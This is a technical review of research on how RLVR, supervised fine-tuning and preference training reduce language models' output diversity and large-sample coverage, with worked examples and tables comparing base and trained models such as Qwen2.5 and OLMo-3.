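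Countdown is a favorable case for this finding, since only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after the opening. On long problems, mistakes after the opening also limit which approaches succeed. Zhou and Li measured how much the first calculation varied on six standard mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 base models and versions trained by RLVR. Its entropy was 30% lower after training in the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% lower in the 14-billion-parameter model. One question asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given that 110 are left after several changes. The 7-billion base model worked backward from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and it set up the same equation in 53 of them.

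This narrowing was slight in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferred answers, then RLVR. RLVR raised accuracy from 51% to 61% but lowered the entropy of the first calculation only from 1.27 to 1.14. OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in both its data and its earlier training, so it is unclear which part of the recipe preserved the variety.

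Most of the accuracy gain comes from choices made after the opening. In an experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model worked on hard mathematics problems, using the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This recovered most of the benefit of training and kept much of the base model's variety. Using only the trained model's opening recovered less than half of the benefit. With the same opening, the trained model's later choices added 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the total gain. If Zhou and Li's result carries over to such problems, training reduces variety mostly at the start of a solution and improves accuracy mostly later on, so the loss of variety may not be necessary for the improvement.

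### Whether falling entropy is harmful

A model can become more certain because it has stopped making mistakes, because it has settled on one way of phrasing things, or because it has dropped a good method. Yu and colleagues separate these possibilities with an exact formula. It applies to the entropy of complete responses, which is different from the average token entropy that training software reports. If p is the model's chance of success on a problem, then

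total entropy = uncertainty about success + (1 − p) × variety among failures + p × (variety of correct strategies + variety of wording within a strategy).

The first term, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is highest when the model succeeds half the time (p = 1/2). The full version also separates correct answers with sound reasoning from those with unsound reasoning.

Suppose a model succeeds half the time. Its failures are spread evenly over eight texts, and its successes over two strategies with two wordings each. Training then raises its success rate to 90%. In one outcome it keeps both strategies, and in the other it drops one and writes the remaining one in four equally likely wordings. The table shows what each part contributes to total entropy, in rounded figures.

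| Part of the total | Before training | Both strategies kept | One strategy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about success | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Variety among failures | 1.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variety of correct strategies | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Variety of wording | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| Total entropy | 2.43 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Total entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, so the total can't reveal whether a strategy has disappeared.

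Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five other training objectives, several of them designed to control entropy. Final entropy did not predict which model would be most accurate. GTPO, one of the five, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models scored 61% and 71% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 64% and 72% for ordinary GRPO. Among the 3B models, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. Among the 7B models, KL-Cov had the highest average.

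The exact rankings deserve little weight because each model was trained from a single random seed, and three of the five benchmarks contain only 30 or 40 problems. On those three, one extra correct answer moves a score by about three points. GTPO's results are harder to dismiss as noise because its entropy was very low and its MATH500 accuracy was very close to GRPO's.

Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 of the models compared. Harder questions might explain the difference, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each model had both succeeded and failed at least eight times. Failures still had higher entropy in every model, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. Average entropy can therefore drop just because the model succeeds more often. If failed attempts average 0.6 and successful ones 0.3, raising the success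 rate from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.48 to 0.36, even if entropy within each group stays the same.

The models lost some variety among their sound solutions during training. Yu and colleagues sorted these solutions by core strategy, checked the sorting against human judgments, and calculated the effective number of strategies as the exponential of the strategy distribution's entropy. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. Every trained model with reportable results had a lower effective number than its base model. The 3-billion-parameter models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number, and the 7-billion-parameter models retained between 85.9% and 96.2%. Models trained with GTPO retained the least at both sizes, while those trained with ordinary GRPO retained 94% at 3 billion parameters and 90% at 7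 billion.

These losses are much smaller than the 43% and 67% that Zhou and Li measured on Countdown. Zhou and Li counted each distinct arithmetic expression as a separate solution, while Yu and colleagues grouped solutions that shared a strategy. The training runs also differed in length and method. Neither study gives a general estimate of how much RLVR narrows a model.

Entropy seems to be a better guide to the variety of a model's attempts than to its accuracy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping limits and tested each version on grade-school mathematics. Models with higher entropy were more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, but their average accuracy showed no clear relationship with entropy. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper clipping limit raised the average chance of at least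 one success in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5% across four benchmarks, while average accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 38.2%. The lower entropy with the limit in place would therefore mainly hurt users who sample many answers and can check them.

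## Which problems the trained model can still solve with many attempts

A model trained on outcome rewards usually solves more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base model often solves more when each gets hundreds. This can happen because most of the gain at one attempt comes from problems the base model already solved fairly often, while the trained model almost never solves some harder problems that the base model occasionally solved.

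Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 5%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The table shows the average pass@k over the two problems, where pass@k for a problem with success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
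| 8 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The base model overtakes the trained model at the fifth attempt. By then the trained model has almost certainly solved the first problem, and further attempts rarely solve the second. It could still solve the second problem, but it would need about 3,300 attempts to match the base model's 96% chance of solving it in 64. Pass@k at large k therefore measures which problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

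### The crossover in trained models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models overtake versions that other groups had trained with RLVR when both get many attempts. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, allowing 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding problems and mathematics questions with images.

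The trained models solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a run of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows percentages on problems the model had not trained on.

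| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in accuracy and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps added three points of accuracy but lowered coverage by more than four. Of the six training algorithms the team compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts, and all six exceeded it on MATH500. The base model's advantage with many attempts is common but not universal, and it depends heavily on how long training lasts.

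The trained model's low entropy explains only part of its drop in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which spreads out the next-token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left accuracy at one attempt about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

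### Whether the base model is only guessing

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 6% chance of finding the right one in 64 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model that writes muddled solutions could therefore score well when given many attempts, even if it can't solve the problems.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such lucky answers account for the crossover. They count an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and call this score CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought". They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its version after RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter score on the 2024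 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data cutoff.

The result was less clear on the other three benchmarks. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions in relatively few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest the reason is that the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics problems and answers in other forms. The evidence that the trained model keeps its advantage over many attempts therefore comes from two competitions with 30 problems each.

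The trained model's lead also depends on the judge, since there were too many solutions to check by hand. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, ran it several times on each solution, and manually checked its verdicts on some of the hardest problems. Even rare mistakes matter when a model gets many attempts. If 100 of the base model's attempts reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves 1% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Such wrong approvals help the base model, so they can't explain the trained model's lead, but wrongly rejecting sound but untidy solutions could.

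Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck should matter most. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. Yue and colleagues also removed AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18.

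These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes are often real. Guessing also cannot explain the losses on coding problems, where a program must pass a set of tests, or in the experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues, where a computer checked every step of the proofs. The objection about guessing is strongest for short numerical answers at around a thousand attempts, and much weaker at 16 or 32 attempts unless the questions are multiple-choice.

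### How the loss spreads between problems

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that models lose coverage even on the problems they train on, so the loss is not only a result of specializing in those problems. They counted how many problems a training run had solved at least once so far, and compared this with how many the unchanged base model solved given the same total number of attempts at each problem. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, the training runs led at first but eventually solved fewer problems than the base models did.

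In the training runs, the model also gave fewer distinct final answers, even on problems it had not yet solved. This is surprising because a group of attempts with no correct answer produces no reward update, and the KL penalty only pulls the model back towards the base model. If the model had separate parameters for each problem, it would keep answering the unsolved ones exactly as the base model does.

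The same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so as the model learns to concentrate on one answer to each problem it can solve, it starts doing the same on those it can't. It then stops producing unusual answers, one of which might have been correct. Song and colleagues call this a transfer of diversity degradation, and they propose exploration bonuses to counter it.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for the effect of one problem on another. Suppose a small update uses solution y to problem x. The log-probability of solution y′ to a different problem x′ then changes by approximately

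η × A × [∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′)],

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and π is the policy. Each ∇ term is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that solution more likely. If the two directions mostly agree, reinforcing y also helps y′. If they conflict, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely, even though the update did not involve problem x′ at all.

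Nguyen and colleagues tracked how likely small Qwen and Llama models were to produce correct solutions that the base model had written. These solutions became less likely as training continued. After about 300 steps, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts), averaged over four benchmarks, had fallen below the base model's. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions came with larger drops in pass@128. This suggests that some of the change was a real loss of ability, though a change in writing style could also make old solutions less likely.

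The trained model is most likely to lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) defines these as problems with a success rate below 10% but at least a 40% chance of being solved in 256 attempts. At a success rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so training on other problems can suppress a rare solution before it appears often enough to be reinforced.

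Zhou tested this explanation by changing how training treats such problems. If the base model failed all eight attempts at a problem, training left out the reward for that problem and only pulled the model towards its original behavior. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary GRPO lost. It also gave higher accuracy at one attempt, so improving accuracy did not require losing the rare solutions.

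### The same reward with a different algorithm

In principle, outcome rewards could also improve a model without narrowing it. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. Evolution strategies make small random changes to all of a model's parameters, score each altered copy, and then move the original model towards the changes that scored well. Both methods rewarded correct answers and used about the same amount of computation.

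Three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K, and each was tested on six benchmarks. The GRPO-trained model scored below its base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, where 32 guesses will almost always include the right answer. Without them, the count is 10 of 12.

| Average over three models and six benchmarks | 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
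|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 80.6% |
| GRPO | 50.3% | 79.5% |
| Evolution strategies | 49.0% | 81.5% |

Evolution strategies kept and slightly extended coverage, but they improved accuracy less. Since coverage tends to fall late in training, a method might show the same advantage simply because it had learned less. The result also depended on the setting. When Ba and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on harder mathematics, GRPO's average at 32 attempts was slightly above the base model's (78.0% against 77.4%), though below that of evolution strategies (78.9%).

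### Problems that only the trained model solves

*The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues, argues on theoretical grounds that RLVR cannot add new solutions. It proves that if the base model gives a correct solution a probability of exactly zero, training on the model's own attempts can never discover it. However, as the paper acknowledges, real language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so the theorem does not rule out any solution for them.

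Another of their theorems puts an upper bound on how much probability one update can give to a very rare solution. The bound contains a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the KL coefficient. At DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, this factor is about 70 billion, so the bound is too loose to be meaningful.

In the experiments, a solution counted as available if it was probable enough to turn up in a realistic number of attempts. Training made some correct solutions newly available but generally made more unavailable. The number of available solutions can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

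Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked which problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B became able or unable to solve during 20 training passes over a set of mathematics problems. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but losses kept accumulating and eventually outnumbered the gains. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem might look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next, even with no training in between.

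A second experiment is better evidence that training can add solutions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these problems, so they used a simpler algorithm that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes it less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. When they trained only on problems the model solved more often, pass@256 tended to fall.

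Researchers have concluded that most updates in standard training do little to increase coverage, the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost always solve the problem within 256. More training on that problem makes the model more consistent but can't add much coverage, and it may make the model worse at other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

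This seems to conflict with the results of ProRL's unusually long training run. According to Wu and colleagues, its developers blamed earlier negative results on a focus on mathematics. They suggested that base models may already be so practiced in mathematics that RLVR stalls unless entropy is carefully controlled. ProRL considerably improved pass@k at large k on Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic and puzzle tasks that its base model handled badly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports lasting gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, and plateaus on others. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

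Longer training reduced coverage in experiments by both Yue's and Chen's teams, so extra steps alone are unlikely to explain ProRL's gains. The choice of tasks probably matters more. When a base model often solves a kind of problem, training can remove many of its rare solutions, whereas coverage can mostly only rise on problems it almost never solves. Wen and colleagues cite another example, AceReason-Nemotron, which reportedly improved pass@k up to 1,024 attempts and kept a clear lead on a recent coding benchmark.

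### Combining skills the model already has

A model might also solve new problems by combining steps it already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach this. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more limited result for chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the model had first imitated solutions to two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the individual parts.

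Other results depend on what the training data contains. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills greatly improved each skill but rarely improved the ability to combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Average accuracy was 69%, compared with 40% under ordinary RLVR, for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78%, compared with 58%, for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

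*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on the number puzzle Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practiced with and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. These results show that outcome rewards can teach skills that extend beyond the training examples. Most of the results are average accuracies, though, so they don't establish that the base model would have failed with hundreds of attempts.

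Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for an agent with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. Some questions, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, needed one search to find out what to search for next. Of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. A third model, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions, solved 73.

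On questions whose searches depended on each other, the trained agent's many attempts solved five that it could not solve before training and failed one that it could. It also gained five and lost one on questions whose two searches were independent. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time in either group alone, and one at least as uneven as the combined ten gains and two losses would occur about 4% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the agent had not trained on, it gained three and lost three. This is modest evidence that training can expand the set of problems an agent can solve when a task requires several dependent actions.

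### How many attempts matter in practice

The base model's advantage at large k (many attempts per problem) is mostly irrelevant to users who ask only once or can't check the answers. Few people ask a chatbot the same question 256 times, and those who ask once get the full benefit of training. A correct answer among hundreds is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is.

However, the base model can take the lead with far fewer attempts. In the tests by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, it overtook the GRPO model at eight attempts on MATH-500 and drew level at about 16 on the 2025 AIME. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 77.5% with one attempt and the base model 76.2% with two. On the AIME, the corresponding scores were 10.8% and 11.4%. For someone with a reliable checker, one attempt from the trained model was therefore worth roughly two from the base model. That saving is useful,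 but small for a system that can make dozens of attempts.

Systems that use many attempts exist wherever software can test the candidates, as in programming and formal proof. Zhou points out that search, repair and reranking all depend on a correct solution appearing among the attempts. Reinforcement learning depends on this too, so a model that no longer produces rare correct solutions is also harder to improve with further training.

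### What is known about larger models

Wen and colleagues observed in 2025 that most RLVR studies had used models with no more than 32 billion parameters because larger experiments cost too much. Their own largest models had 32 billion parameters, as did Yue and colleagues'. The 2026 coverage experiments by Zhou, Chen, Ba, Zhai and their colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The crossover still appeared at the top of this range, where a 32-billion-parameter model showed the nine-point gap on Minerva.

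These experiments can't show whether frontier models have lost coverage. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a closed model because they don't have access to its base model. The results on smaller models are also mixed. Long training on familiar mathematics reduced coverage, while ProRL's broader training increased it on tasks where the base model was weak.

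## Loss of variety after training on human preferences

Chat models were losing variety before RLVR became common, and many researchers blamed RLHF. They called the problem mode collapse, meaning that a model mostly gives a few of the many acceptable responses. Most released models now go through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then often RLVR, so researchers need to measure variety after each stage to find the cause.

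### The first reports

The best-known early report was Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from an AI safety company about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model's next-word probabilities were much more concentrated than its base model's, and the post's original title attributed the change to RLHF. The author later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned it to imitate samples that people rated highly. In that post's early tests, text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than their base models.

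In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs but could greatly reduce the variety of their outputs, according to Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026). Variety fell both among responses to the same prompt and among responses to different prompts.

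Tomihari proposes a mechanism that would apply to both preference rewards and outcome rewards. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and its last layer computes the logits from that vector. In two small models, the vectors for different texts tended to point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction). So when training rewards a token in one context, part of the update also raises that token's logit in other contexts. The model sampled the token itself, so the token was probably already likely, and the reward makes the model more certain. The argument covers only one of the two parts of each update, so we can't tell from it how much variety a given reward will remove.

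### How a preference for typical text narrows a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters themselves are one cause. People tend to like familiar, predictable text, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to favor typical answers. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log a(y),

where u(y) is the response's real quality, a(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model is proportional to a(y) e^(r(y)/β), as in the derivation for outcome rewards. Substituting the new reward gives

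a(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β).

The typicality preference raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones. Suppose the base model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, and α is only 0.1. The split becomes 69–31 at β = 0.1, 92–8 at β = 0.02, and 99–1 at β = 0.01.

With a pure right-or-wrong reward, the 60–40 split would change only if training missed the optimum. Biased preference rewards would reduce the variety of the model's outputs even if training reached the optimum.

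To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The response with the higher probability under the base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. These estimates use log-probability per token, so they can't simply replace the 0.1 in the example. They may also overstate the bias, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may be both more probable and more helpful.

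The same paper also contains evidence that preferences are not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 write poems after each stage of its training, and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between poems. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. More than half of the original variety was lost before preference training began, and DPO roughly halved what remained.

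A different prompt recovered much of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues used verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several responses and their probabilities instead of a single response. After DPO, this prompt brought the poems back to about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Asking Zhou and Li's Countdown model for a different method barely helped, so prompting may restore variety better in poems than in solution methods.

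The difference between what a model can describe and what it produces is largest for random choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a uniform random choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases the favored option's logit was over 14 higher than its rival's, making it more than a million times as likely. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites Jang and colleagues' finding that this concentration on one option gets worse at every training stage after the base model.

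### Different models, similar answers

Switching to another model may not restore much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and sampled 50 responses per request from each of more than 70 models. They measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. For the 25 models they report in detail, responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

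In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that these numbers are less striking than they look. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a format and some vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. In the original study's data, responses with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

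One of the original examples was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses from 15 recent models and in 90.2% of responses from 43 of the original models. The responses varied little, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. But rivers are among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose one.

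Neither study identifies a cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of training data or train on text from each other's models. If so, preference training may not be what made the models alike.

### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made the most direct comparison of training stages. They used OLMo-3, the 7-billion-parameter model in which Zhou and Li had found only slight narrowing from RLVR. Its developers released versions from three training routes that share a base model:

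- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and RLVR.
- Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million examples without written-out reasoning, drawn from a wider range of sources. DPO and RLVR followed.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RLVR, in separate runs with different rewards.

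Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. They removed the Think models' chains of thought and compared only the final responses. Their main measure is 1 minus the average similarity between the responses' embeddings, so 0 means that all the responses have essentially the same meaning. The table shows how much each stage changed this score, as a percentage of the base model's score.

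| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, the base model was the most varied, followed by the RL-Zero models and then the models that went through all the stages. Think lost most of its variety while imitating its two teachers. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the teachers' solutions were too alike. Fine-tuning on Instruct's broader data recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost, which supports this explanation. However, that data also changed the format of the responses, and no experiment changed only the number of teachers.

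DPO reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little left to lose. The size of a training stage's effect therefore depends on what came before it. Human taste can't fully explain the variety lost during DPO, because some of Instruct's preference pairs were based on a GPT model's judgments.

On average, the final RLVR stage made little difference to variety in either full route. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, however, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Most of the loss was among correct solutions, whose variety score fell from 0.137 to 0.074 while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%.

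### What the RL-Zero models gave up

The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety but improved much less. The table compares two of them with the base model and the two finished models. The three accuracy columns are for GSM8K, IFEval (a test of following checkable instructions) and HumanEval (a set of coding problems). The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's stories to the base model's.

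| Model | Variety kept | Mathematics | Instructions | Coding | Stories preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 56% | 45% | 2% | n/a |
| RL-Zero, instruction rewards | 99% | 50% | 60% | 1% | 52% |
| RL-Zero, code-test rewards | 88% | 58% | 47% | 3% | 55% |
| Think | 38% | 93% | 79% | 88% | 97% |
| Instruct | 34% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 97% |

The model trained with instruction-following rewards got better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and its stories were hardly better than the base model's. The model trained with code-test rewards lost more variety and still solved very few coding problems. Some of the base model's variety is mistakes and poor writing, which a developer would want to remove.

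Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards preserve less variety, with instruction rewards preserving the most, code tests the least and mathematics in between. Their results support this ranking only weakly. The 99% figure falls to about 93% without one task, predicting a program's output, on which variety doubled. A run with general rewards kept about 87%, slightly less than the code run. Another code run, trained for longer, solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems and kept 94% of the base model's variety on the eight tasks involving summaries, instructions, stories and open-ended questions, compared with 85% for the shorter run. Code-test rewards can therefore improve coding substantially with little loss of variety on other tasks.

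Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out a chain of thought makes answers more alike. When they made the Think model skip its reasoning, variety stayed low on 12 of the 15 tasks, which suggests that training had changed the answers themselves. On the other three, all summarization tasks, variety roughly doubled but quality fell sharply. They conclude that changing how the model is used cannot fix the loss of variety on its own, but they did not test prompts like those of Zhang and colleagues, which recovered much of the variety in Tulu 3's poems.

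### Losing wording and losing ideas

A model can vary its wording while repeating the same idea. For stories, the base OLMo-3 scored 0.23 on a measure of varied wording and the finished Think model scored 0.80. Over the same training, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and in three separate responses a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold.

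The final RLVR stage had a much smaller effect. It made wording slightly more uniform on nearly all tasks, while variety of meaning rose slightly in Think and fell slightly in Instruct.

Embeddings can't fully separate ideas from style, so a fall in these scores doesn't show exactly how many ideas a model has lost. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this when they reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Embedding measures of variety rose substantially, and the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could have been due to chance.

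On contested questions, losing ideas could also mean losing viewpoints. Both finished OLMo-3 models, Think and Instruct, lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics. In a separate test of whether responses contradict each other, Think's responses still conflicted slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's agreed more often. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency.

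### Which stage causes which loss

Imitation caused the largest losses in the two model families with stage-by-stage results. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in OLMo-3 Think and 54% in Tulu 3's poems. Variety also collapsed in text-davinci-002 after imitation. The models lost variety in content as well as style. Rewards may still have contributed indirectly, because DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's teachers, had learned from outcome and preference rewards, and a model that imitates a narrow teacher is likely to become narrow too.

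Preference training can cause a large further loss of variety if the model still has some left. In OLMo-3 Instruct, it removed 23% of the base model's variety, and in Tulu 3's poems, it removed about half of what remained. Typicality bias is a plausible cause, especially for open-ended requests with many equally good answers, but no experiment has removed the bias from the preference data and measured how much variety remains after training.

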